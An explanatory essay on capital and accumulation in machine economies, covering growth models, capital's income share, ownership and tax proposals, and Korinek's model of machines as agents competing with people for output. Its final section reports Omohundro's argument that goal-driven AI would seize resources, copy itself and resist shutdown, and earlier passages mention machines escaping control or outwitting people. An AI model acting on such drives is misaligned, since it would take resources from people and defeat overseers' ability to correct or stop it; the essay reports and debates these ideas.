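# Capital and Capital Accumulation in Machine Economies

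## What capital is and how it accumulates

Capital is the stock of produced things that people use to make other things, such as factories, ships, software, computer chips and robots. An economy can make more capital by setting aside part of what it produces, but it cannot make more workers this way. Economists have long counted machines as capital. People own them, earn income from them, and ultimately consume what they help to make. A machine economy, in which machines do most of the production and most of the investing, would call every part of that description into question, and economists and AI researchers disagree about which parts would still be true. Their arguments depend on a few concepts and one equation.

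### Goods, claims and money

The word "capital" can mean capital goods, ownership claims or money to invest, and people often confuse the three. For a data centre, the capital goods are the building, the cooling plant and the chips. The ownership claims are shares in the company that runs it, which are legal rights to the goods or to their income. The money to invest is the cash that a fund has ready for the next data centre. Selling a share transfers a claim but does not change the number of chips. Money adds to production only once somebody pays a builder or chipmaker for a new capital good.

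The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* now includes a note clarifying that "capital" means factories and data centres as well as money, because some readers had taken it to mean money alone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a skilled human.

Statisticians use a stricter definition. The international standard for national accounts is the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). A draft chapter for it, the United Nations' *Capital account*, defines a fixed asset as a produced asset that producers use repeatedly or continuously for more than a year. Coal doesn't qualify, even if it can be stored for years, because it can be burned only once. Software and databases count as fixed assets, and a trained AI model would seem to as well. American fixed assets were worth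 about $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* (2025).

The UN chapter also distinguishes the legal owner of an asset, who is entitled by law to its benefits, from the economic owner, who accepts the risks of using it and receives the associated benefits. An airline can be the economic owner of a leased plane while a bank holds the title. Legal and economic ownership could diverge further with machines, since a machine might come to control resources without holding title to anything.

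### Return, wear and saving

A capital good is both wealth to its owner and a source of services to whoever produces with it. A truck, for example, is worth a certain sum and provides haulage each year. The OECD's statistical manual *Measuring Capital* (2009) bases its methods on this double role. The marginal product of capital is the extra yearly output from one more unit, with everything else unchanged. It can fall as capital is added. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a third hammer, which is less useful than the first two while people have only two hands.

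In a competitive market, firms pay about as much to use a machine as it adds to the value of their output. The return on capital is this income minus depreciation, as a share of the machine's value. Depreciation is the value the machine loses through physical wear, ordinary obsolescence and accidents. A machine worth $1,000 that adds $150 of output and loses $100 of value each year has a return of 5%. Depreciation rates vary considerably between goods. The old rule of thumb was 5 to 10% a year, and Trammell cites an estimate of 30% for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

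Two more ratios describe the whole economy. The capital share is the part of total income paid to owners of capital rather than to workers. In the developed world it has historically ranged from 20 to 40%. The saving rate is the part of income that people reinvest instead of consuming. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Robert Solow recalled that earlier growth theorists had treated the saving rate as a fact about people's preferences.

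The law of accumulation ties these quantities together. Write K for this year's capital, Y for output, δ for the depreciation rate and s for the saving rate. Next year's capital is this year's, less wear, plus saving:

K(next year) = K − δK + sY

Dividing by K gives capital's growth rate, s × (Y/K) − δ. The first term appears in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956), one of the founding papers of growth theory. With s and δ fixed, the growth rate depends only on Y/K, the output per unit of capital. If Y/K falls as capital accumulates, capital grows more slowly.

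### Why labour is a brake

The return on capital falls as capital accumulates if capital needs workers and the number of workers stays fixed. Suppose output is K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital and L is labour. This is the standard textbook form, called Cobb-Douglas, and the exponent 0.3 is also capital's share of income. If capital doubles and the workforce stays the same, output is multiplied by 2^0.3, a rise of about 23%. The marginal product of capital is multiplied by 2^−0.7, a fall of about 38%, so the owner of each machine earns that much less from it before subtracting wear.

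The table shows such an economy with one unit of labour, a saving rate of 40% and depreciation of 10%. The last column shows an economy in which each unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output, whatever the amount of labour.

| Capital | Output | Saved | Worn out | Growth of capital | Growth without the labour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 15% | 10% |
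| 4 | 1.52 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 5% | 10% |
| 7.2 | 1.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0% | 10% |

Growth is fast while capital is scarce, then slows and stops at about 7.2 units, where all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines. Owners would probably stop adding machines sooner, because beyond about 4.8 units an additional machine no longer produces enough to cover its own wear. A higher saving rate only raises the level at which growth stops. At a rate of 50%, capital stops growing at about 10 units, with output a tenth higher.

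Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) works out the general case with a labour force that grows at a steady rate. If the ratio of capital to labour is below its equilibrium, capital grows faster than labour; if it is above, capital grows more slowly. Capital eventually grows at the same rate as labour, and output per worker then rises only if technology improves. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, reports that such improvements have made workers in the developed world about 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution.

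This rests on an assumption that Solow's paper states in a footnote: "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." Saving can add machines but cannot increase the supply of labour. Artificial labour is AI capacity that does the work of labour but that firms build, own and accumulate like capital. It would remove this restriction.

### Accumulation without the brake

Suppose output depends on capital alone, so that Y = A × K, with A a constant. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output per unit of capital is now A however much capital there is, and the growth rate becomes sA − δ. With A = 0.5, s = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, each machine makes half a machine's worth of output a year. People put two fifths of that into new machines, which adds 20% to the stock, and wear removes 10%. The economy therefore grows by 10% a year and doubles about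 every seven years. The return on capital stays at A − δ, or 40%, because no shortage of workers reduces it as capital grows.

The saving rate now has a permanent effect on growth, so raising it from 40% to 50% increases growth from 10% to 15% a year for good. Depreciation matters as much. If capital depreciated at 30% a year, as GPUs do, the same economy with a 40% saving rate would shrink by 10% a year. (Some of that 30% is presumably older chips losing value to newer ones, and a chip that has lost value can still compute.) If technology also raises A every year, growth speeds up.

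Economists knew this linear model long before anyone applied it to AI, and mostly dismissed it. In *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, Rebelo (1990) reports the usual objections that labour and land seem to play no part in it. He showed that a weaker form of the model survives both objections. Lasting growth needs only a "core" of capital goods that producers can make using, directly and indirectly, only inputs they can accumulate. Goods outside the core may depend on inputs that cannot be accumulated. Rebelo had human skill in mind as part of the core, since people can accumulate it by training. Whether machines could form such a core without people, and how fast it could grow, depends on what each industry must buy from the others. Input–output tables record these purchases.

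In Rebelo's version, making machines takes only machines, while making consumer goods takes both machines and a fixed amount of land. The two sectors therefore grow at different rates. If capital grows by 10% a year and has an exponent of 0.3 in the production function for consumer goods, consumption grows by only about 3%. The machine sector could grow very fast while food, clothing and housing improve at an ordinary pace.

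Limited land and minerals could also slow the accumulation of machines. Trammell and Korinek estimate that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources and see little sign of a rise, so they expect this constraint to be weak for a long time.

### Substitutes and complements

Whether an economy stalls for lack of workers or can do without them depends on how well capital can substitute for labour, which is a matter of degree. Economists classify this by what happens to shares of income. Two inputs are gross complements if adding more of one lowers that input's share, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. Hammers and carpenters are complements. If a workshop keeps buying hammers for the same ten carpenters, the extra hammers soon become nearly worthless, while employers compete for good carpenters. Driverless cars and drivers are substitutes. A taxi firm that adds driverless cars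 to its fleet carries more passengers without hiring anyone, and a growing part of the fares goes to the cars' owners. The Cobb-Douglas production function is the borderline case, in which the shares stay constant.

Solow had already worked through a case beyond that border. In his example, output is (a√K + √L)², where a is a constant, and production can continue with either input alone. As capital per worker rises, output per unit of capital falls toward a² but stays above it. If saving is high enough, capital per worker grows without limit. With a = 1, labour earns half of all income when there is one unit of capital per worker, and one eleventh when there are a hundred.

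On balance, the evidence that capital and labour have been complements looks much stronger than the evidence that they have been good substitutes. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital has been a good substitute for labour for centuries, so that accumulation by the rich kept raising their share. Trammell thinks he was wrong about the past. He cites a literature review covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly worked on saving labour, which would be an odd priority if labour were not a bottleneck. And if capital could already multiply without more workers, each advance in technology should have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady. Britain and France in the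 middle of the 20th century fit Piketty's view better, because capital became scarcer relative to output and its share fell, whereas its share should have risen if capital and labour were complements. Trammell offers several explanations for this, including heavy regulation of capital.

None of this settles the future, because the relation between capital and labour can change as machines take over tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labour may well be complements at any fixed level of automation, but machines take on more tasks as data and capital accumulate, until capital dominates production. Trammell and Korinek add that this needs no sudden breakthrough. If someone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, however high, wages that keep rising will eventually make it worth buying. The end point is full automation, where machines can do every task that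 production needs. In Restrepo's (2025) model of an economy with AGI, growth eventually follows the supply of computing power and labour's share of income approaches zero, although people may keep some work that growth does not depend on.

### Capital, manager, owner

The machines discussed so far are property, but a machine can also be a manager or an owner. As a manager, it decides what to do with capital that belongs to people, as fund managers and company directors do now. Trammell expects AI advisers to make the investment decisions and AI entrepreneurs to found the firms, while people, trusts or even a state keep the ownership claims. As an owner, a machine controls resources and decides how to use them, with or without legal title.

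Current law does not allow a machine to own assets. The United Nations' *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, another draft chapter of the accounting standard, lists only two kinds of unit that can own them: households, which consist of natural persons, and legal or social entities such as companies and governments. A machine is neither, though it could run a company. In practice, a manager differs from an owner in that somebody can take the resources back, and legal title is a poor guide to whether anybody can. A reader who posted several objections under Trammell's essay argued that capital will probably end up with AIs, because fast change creates new forms of capital and the AIs will know more about them than people do.

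### What production is for

Ordinary theory assumes that the whole process ends in people consuming something. Adam Smith thought this too obvious to prove, writing in 1776 that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production" (Liberty Fund, *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production*). He was criticizing mercantilists, who treated production as an end in itself. The United Nations chapter likewise defines consumption as satisfying "human wants or needs", and under its definitions ordinary companies produce and accumulate but do no final consuming.

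The accumulation equation contains no such rule. If the saving rate in the machine economy above is 1, capital grows by 40% a year, doubling about every two years, while people get nothing. Rebelo calls this "the path of pure accumulation". His model avoids it because its households save in order to consume later. That reason no longer applies if something other than a household sets the saving rate.

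Four positions on machine economies start from this account of capital. In the first, machines remain capital however capable they become, and people continue to own them and what they produce. In the second, machines are economic agents that have a claim on output alongside people, because they use it to maintain, improve and multiply themselves. In the third, accumulation would gradually stop serving human ends, whoever legally owns the capital, because competition favours whatever reinvests most. In the fourth, the category of capital would itself stop applying, along with the distinction between capital and labour. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes a similar complaint, that economists change the parameters of their models but keep the structure.

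## The view that machines remain capital owned by people

People often own things they could not make, run or understand. Few shareholders in a chipmaker can design a chip, and a retired teacher can live on the profits of companies she knows little about. Managers run the companies, and courts enforce the owners' claims. On the view that machines remain capital, very capable AI would extend this arrangement. AI systems would run the factories, choose the investments and found new companies, and the income would go to the owners.

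Existing law and the incentives of AI companies and governments give good reason to hold this view. The law already treats machines as property, and a machine does not gain property rights by becoming more capable. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander points out that an AI company always has an interest in telling its AI to follow the company, and that a government would want the AI to follow the government. Neither would benefit from an AI that kept the proceeds of its work.

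Trammell gives the fullest version of the view in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They assume that people will own the capital and ask which people. Unless governments tax capital heavily and progressively across the world, they argue, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines take over the work, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for the long run.

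### Why accumulation used to limit itself

In Piketty's account, inequality grows because the rich save a larger part of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on what they save. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel accept this but add that concentrated ownership of something causes much income inequality only if the thing earns a large share of all income. For example, two private firms produce 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects the distribution of income. So it matters whether capital's share of income rises or falls as the rich accumulate capital.

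Some who hold this view compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who alone digs a new well earns more. If every owner digs, the price of water falls proportionally more than the quantity rises, so the owners together earn less and everyone who drinks water gains. Hammers and factories have been like these wells for as long as they needed workers.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. Capital and labour are gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. With technology and σ held constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional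 to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ). The table shows the results for an economy in which capital initially receives a third of all income.

| σ | Capital share after capital per worker doubles | Capital share after it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 28% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 61% |

The values 0.3 and 0.9 come from *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, in which Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average estimate was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they allowed for publication bias and for two choices of method that tend to raise the result. Trammell and Patel rely on a survey of 2,419 estimates by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, which covers studies published between 1961 and 2017. The estimates in both surveys are for machines that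 needed people. Knoblach and colleagues found no agreement among economists on the value of σ, and they attribute most of the disagreement to how each study models technical change.

Capital per worker has grown many times over since the Industrial Revolution, without the collapse in the capital share shown in the top row of the table. Trammell and Patel's explanation is that technology kept letting each worker use more capital, so spending on capital and labor grew in step, as it does for left and right shoes. If Piketty were right, the steady share would be a coincidence. They also cite evidence that, among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares, as one would expect if capital and labor are complements. Even mid-century Britain and France may fit this pattern. Matthew Rognlie, whom they cite, found that the capital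 stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions there after he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and relative prices.

Capital's share of income may have begun to rise, and in American business outside farming it has recently been as high as 44%. But in a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind said that the accounting has changed considerably over the past few decades, and he cited a paper in which labour's share has not fallen at all when measured by a consistent method.

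### From a larger share to all of it

Under full automation, an additional robot can produce without a worker, and robots stay useful as they multiply. Capital and labour are then gross substitutes, and Trammell and Patel conclude that the share of income going to robot owners will rise to 1. In a note added in January 2026, they explain that this holds even if some jobs remain, as long as capital is abundant and machines can make a close substitute for each good or service. The remaining jobs might pay very high wages, but those wages would be a negligible part of a much larger total income.

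The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds easy substitution plausible but objects to the last step, because capital's rising share can settle at 60 or 80%. With σ at 2, as in the bottom row of the table, capital per worker would have to grow about 320-fold for capital's share to reach 90%, and about 39,000-fold for it to reach 99%. Albrecht concludes that labour's share vanishes only if capital grows without limit or if machines substitute perfectly for people. But perfect substitution is not enough by itself, because if output is aK + bL, each worker still adds b, and labour's share approaches zero only as capital per worker grows without limit.

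For capital to grow without limit, the next machine must always earn enough to cover depreciation and the return savers require for waiting. Albrecht puts that return at 3 to 5% a year. With depreciation at 30%, most of it obsolescence, a machine would have to earn 33 to 35% of its price every year, however many machines there already were. The progress that makes substitution easier also raises the required return by making machines obsolete sooner, and a shortage of land or energy could push the actual return below it.

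He is right about land and energy, though natural resources earn so little today that the limit may be far off. His point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because chips become obsolete when newer ones offer more computing for the money. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and adds $300 of output a year, a yield of 30%, which falls short of the hurdle. If the price of an equivalent machine drops by 25%, the next buyer pays $750 for the same $300, a yield of 40%, which clears the hurdle. Obsolescence hurts early buyers, but it stops accumulation only if the value of what the machines produce falls about as fast as their price.

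Trammell was less sure of the endpoint in the interview with Patel than in the essay. He said that nothing is fully automated yet if one counts the labour in the whole supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, capital earns only about half of the value. AI will probably raise capital's share to 100% for some goods. But if people quickly have enough of those goods, the value of each unit will fall faster than the quantity rises, and spending will shift to things that people want from other people. Computing followed this pattern until recently. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, yet Patel cited a finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. AI may be changing this, since an H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago.

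Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a person is involved. He would include a doctor who leaves all the paperwork to machines but gives the diagnosis in person. In one of his experiments, with real money at stake, people were willing to pay much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value and the AI-made print lost none. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson also expects people to keep wanting human work. He notes that 81% of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, and that the new jobs paid far better.

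Trammell still expects nearly all income to go to capital. A Mongolian of the distant past, he said, might have predicted that automation would satisfy all demand for yurts, yogurt and horses and leave people spending their money on singers. Instead people found new machine-made things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Imas replied that the question can't be settled with existing data, because nobody has measured what people would pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service. A taste for original art is little evidence of what people would pay for a human tutor or tax adviser. A forecast of whether the capital share will go to 1 therefore depends on a guess about what people will want to buy, as well as on what machines can do.

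### Who would hold the claims

If capital takes nearly all income, incomes become about as unequal as holdings of capital. Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, but the bank report it came from has gone offline and Trammell suspects it was wrong.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held wealth in the same form, a capital share of 1 would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

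But people hold different kinds of capital. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and a cheap house does not help make chips, robots or energy. Company shares stand to gain much more from automation. The richest 1% of households own 54% of public stock, and the poorer half own 1%. These figures imply a Gini coefficient for stock ownership of about 0.9 even if holdings within each group were equal, so the true value is probably well above that.

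Unequal access to private firms widens the gap. Many of the most promising AI companies don't sell shares to the public, so very rich investors can buy into them directly but ordinary retirement accounts cannot. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel follow other economists in attributing this mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders can't easily judge what a secret technique is worth, and publishing it would destroy part of its value, so these firms raise money from large investors who can afford to investigate. As wealth concentrates, going public also becomes less worthwhile, because small investors have less money to invest.

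Small differences in return compound into large differences in wealth. If two equal fortunes grow at 15% and 20% a year, the second is about 3.6 times as large as the first after 30 years. Until now, accumulation has lowered returns and new founders have overtaken old fortunes. Neither would happen in the future Trammell and Patel describe. They think AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings or to value unfamiliar technology, but they doubt the gap would close.

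An earlier essay on the blog No Set Gauge, arguing that capital will matter more than ever after AGI, reaches a similar conclusion by considering talent. Exceptional people are difficult to hire with money alone today, because they are hard to recognise and often care about things other than pay. With AI, anyone who could afford the computing power could run copies of the best worker. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people who started without it would lose their usual way of overtaking those who had it. The essay's main concern is that states would lose a reason to treat their citizens well, since they have done so partly because prosperous, educated workers made them strong.

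Alexander doubts that such an order would be permanent. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax a class of immortal, unemployed plutocrats once growth no longer depended on rewarding them. High returns would also create new wealth gaps among people who began with nothing. If money grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would then have $25 million, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next payment.

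Thompson reasonably asks why any of this would matter if machines met everyone's material needs. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would gladly live in great comfort while somebody else owned a galaxy. He takes the concern about power more seriously, since people with enough wealth can soon turn it into control over others. That concern would be acute in a machine economy, because owners would decide what nearly all production was for.

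### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. Full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But taxing capital would do more damage than it does today, because lower saving would permanently slow growth.

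Capital could also move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she reinvests all her income in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about ten years at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Robots that need no local workforce could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space. The tax would need international agreement, and a country that stayed out might attract so much capital that the others could no longer put pressure on it.

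Even a worldwide tax on capital income would lower wages instead of savers' returns, according to Albrecht, because savers can respond by saving less. Suppose they require a 5% return after tax. With a 50% tax, investments must yield 10% before tax, so people build fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to yield that much. Savers then earn 5% as before, while workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less. The more easily firms can do without machines, the further the capital stock shrinks.

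This objection is serious as long as most people live on wages, which could be decades. It is much weaker in the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, where hardly anyone lives on wages. It also leaves out what governments do with the revenue. Mowshowitz points out that transfers can raise people's consumption whatever happens to wages, and that a very small tax would be enough in such a rich economy, provided someone could still enforce it.

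Other taxes would do less harm but would also do less to spread ownership. Trammell and Patel write that in a linear economy, a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, discourages neither spending nor saving. But it would not stop capital from eventually concentrating completely, which is why they want to redistribute capital itself. A tax on land and minerals would not slow growth or drive anything abroad, but it can't raise more than the small share of income that those resources earn.

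### Ways to spread ownership

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares what governments might do with the money they raise, leaving aside how they raise it. It ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens, from least to most.

| Scheme | Who holds the capital | What citizens have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Gifts, for as long as the owners keep giving |
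| Universal basic income | Private owners | Regular cash, and a vote on taxes and regulation |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Dividends, and a vote for the government that runs the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens | Their own shares, with dividends and usually voting rights |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens | Particular machines or buildings that each owner can direct, shut down or destroy |

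Ownership has a practical advantage over taxation. If a company moves abroad, its home government may lose the tax, but a fund or citizen with shares in it still receives the dividends. Under another proposal, universal basic services, the state would supply necessities such as food and housing for free, without changing who controls capital.

The argument for giving people more control is historical. Industrial economies needed skilled workers, who could organise and strike, and democracy and the welfare state flourished under those conditions. With a basic income, people would depend on the state to keep paying them after it stopped needing their labour. Owners with kill switches could turn off some of the machines, much as workers can strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports elderly, disabled and destitute people whose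 labour earns little. The precedent is imperfect, because the workers who pay for pensions expect to be old one day.

Governments could also give people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho see some reasons not to rely on this. People might save too little or invest badly, which is also a reason to restrict sales of any capital they are given. Widely held capital would protect everyone from a few owners with private fleets of drones, but each buyer would consider only her own benefit. And the state could probably invest, or install kill switches, more cheaply than millions of people acting separately.

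Companies can also limit their owners' gains. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to its non-profit arm. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. But a voluntary cap lasts only as long as the people who control the company want to keep it, and when Alexander wrote, OpenAI was already planning to replace its cap with a more ordinary for-profit structure.

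### Title and control

Most of these schemes, like Trammell and Patel's forecast, depend on legal title continuing to hold. Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it "basic math", but lists several premises they leave unstated. The world must remain fit for people to live in. People must remain the main holders of capital, and others must respect their claims at any scale, up to whole galaxies. The tax proposals also need a government that can collect the taxes. Thompson finds it implausible that an AI able to do everything would remain subject to property law as people understood it in 2025, and thinks the AI would more realistically escape human control. If people did keep control of it, he would expect abundance to change their ideas about property.

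Trammell and Patel consider how people might defend their claims once nobody needs their labour. They write that people can have power because they are needed for production or because they can cause destruction, and that AI may spread the ability to do so widely. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied under the essay that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A state that felt threatened would have a reason to keep its population small and closely confined.

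The view also assumes that owners direct what their machines do. In the future Trammell and Patel describe, everyone with the same budget gets equally good investment advice from AI. An owner might still set the goal and dismiss an AI adviser that ignored it, as a pension fund can dismiss a manager. But a pension fund has auditors, rival managers and courts to help it judge its manager, and in a machine economy AI systems would probably do much of that work too. Alexander suggests that governments check developers' written specifications for their models to see whether the AI should side with the company or the government when the two conflict. A kill switch would give owners more direct control over their machines, though they would still have to recognise when to use it.

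## The view that machines are economic agents with a claim on output

A data centre needs electricity, spare parts and, every few years, new chips. If machines are capital, these are costs people pay for the data centre's services. The economist Anton Korinek instead likens them to human consumption. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, adding that the economic function is the same. On this view, people and machines have always both had a claim on output, and economists have recorded the machines' share as an expense. How well people live then depends on how an economy divides its output between the two, and economic theory doesn't guarantee people the larger share.

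### One description for people and machines

Textbook economics describes people as agents who consume, supply labour, act on preferences and grow in number at a given rate. It describes machines as objects that receive investment, supply capital services, behave as the technology dictates and accumulate by a rule like Solow's. The two descriptions match item by item, so Korinek (2018) merged them in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. In the merged version, a person or a machine is an entity that absorbs output (uses it up to maintain, improve or multiply itself), supplies work, behaves in some describable way and changes in number by a known rule.

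Output in the model is

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

where L_h and L_m are the work that people and machines supply and A_h and A_m are the productivity of that work. T is something useful that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy. The market clears when people and machines together absorb everything the economy produces:

X_h + X_m = Y

The last piece is the law of motion. If each entity of kind i absorbs x_i, then

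N_i(next period) = G_i(x_i) × N_i

The growth function G equals 1 when each entity absorbs just enough to replace itself, which is its subsistence level, and exceeds 1 when it absorbs more. This is Thomas Malthus's theory of population, with machines added as a second population that depends on the same land.

The requirement on behaviour is weak, since an observer only has to be able to describe the entity as if it were maximizing something, whether a utility function or its own growth. In a later talk, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) offered a definition from evolutionary psychology on which agents are constructs of our minds. We attribute a goal to something because doing so helps us predict it. Bees, bee colonies and horses all qualify. Horses worked alongside farmers for centuries and ate part of the harvest, until tractors made them useless and their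 numbers collapsed.

Korinek uses the term "absorption frontier" for all the combinations of people and machines that an economy can sustain indefinitely. The frontier's shape shows whether machines crowd people out or support more of them.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration. They use a special case from an earlier talk, Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, in which a machine does the same work as a person but does more or less of it. Let one machine do the work of *a* people, let there be 100 units of land, and let output be

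Y = √((N_h + aN_m) × 100)

Each person and each machine absorbs 1 unit of output per period. Without machines, the economy supports 100 people.

When 100 people are working the land, one more worker adds only half a unit of output. A machine adds *a*/2 units and uses 1. If *a* is below 2, the machine uses more than it adds, and people have to make up the difference. With *a* = 1.5, each of the first machines displaces half a person. If *a* is above 2, the machine produces a surplus that people can live on. The table shows the frontier for *a* = 4.

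| Machines | People | Output | Wage of one person | Share of land income going to machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 25 | 125 | 150 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 67 | 133 | 200 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 125 | 125 | 250 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.17 | 44% |
| 292 | 58 | 350 | 0.14 | 71% |
| 400 | 0 | 400 | 0.13 | 100% |

The human population peaks at about 133, alongside 67 machines. Wages have halved by then, and people make up the loss with income from land. Of the 133 units they absorb, 33 come from work and 100 from rent. A machine at this point earns exactly its upkeep. Any further machine adds less than it absorbs, so it can survive only if it receives some of the income from land. The human population then falls because people lose the land. Comparative advantage means they could always sell their labour, but near the bottom of the table a person without land would earn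 only about an eighth of what it takes to live.

People in rich countries don't multiply until they reach subsistence, so it may be more natural to read the example in terms of living standards. If the population stays at 100, people do best with 75 machines, when each person gets 1.25 units instead of 1. By 200 machines, the gain is gone. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, also point out that a human decline need not involve starvation. The population could decline just because more and more people decide that, at the prices they face, they can't afford the children they want.

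Better machines raise both the human peak and the size of a machine-only economy. With *a* = 10, the human peak is about 278 and a machine-only economy holds 1,000. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to become more productive and cheaper to reproduce as computing power per dollar keeps doubling, while the human body still needs about as much food and space as it ever did.

How soon any of this would matter depends heavily on land's share of income. Land earns half of all income in the illustration, whereas Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources today below 5%. With a share of 5% and *a* = 4, the human population would grow several billionfold before machines began to reduce it. That figure assumes the constant shares of the Cobb-Douglas form, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. If land and machines are gross complements instead, the decline comes much sooner. It could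 also come later, since machines might find ways around each shortage, for example by collecting solar energy beyond Earth.

### An economy without people

The last row of the table describes an economy in which machines produce only for machines. Korinek thinks such an economy could function well, and he rejects the common belief that production needs people to buy the products. The market-clearing condition requires only that something absorb the output, and that thing need not be conscious. A computer virus, for example, takes up memory and processing time and multiplies without experiencing anything.

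Korinek has shown that the idea of a machine-only economy is coherent, which was worth showing because many people think it is absurd. The accounts of such an economy balance in the model, but the model assumes that machines can do every job, including making and repairing other machines. It also doesn't explain how anyone would finance the transition.

Machines might come to command resources within the existing property system, by receiving an endowment or by accumulating wealth because they are more productive or more patient than people. They could also do so outside that system, by outwitting the people they deal with or taking things by force. In another talk, *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, Korinek (2018) distinguishes property rights from actual control over where resources go. He sees large technology companies as an early case, because they spend heavily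 on maintaining and improving themselves while their shareholders have little control. The comparison is imperfect because people run these companies and take salaries from them, and shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares.

Korinek also derives a long-run result, which he calls the "Law of Iron Population". If machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population both tend to zero. This does not happen if people keep all the property, if machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that human goods require, or if machines need something that only human labour can make.

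### Why a machine would gather resources

To explain why a machine would want more than its upkeep, Korinek draws on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. The robot would still have a use for money, which could buy chess books, tutors and more computing power for choosing its moves. Unless its designers are very careful, he argues, the robot will try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, copy itself onto other machines and resist being turned off.

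Almost any goal that takes time to achieve is easier to achieve with more energy, equipment and money, so systems with goals quite different from chess have the same reason to collect them. They also have a reason to hurry. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents has universal drives* (2013), a system that acquires resources early can use them for longer and keep competitors from getting them.

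Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) replies that the argument is mistaken about what a program's goal is. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that set. More computing power improves the search but cannot make the program consider robbing a bank, because that is not a chess move.

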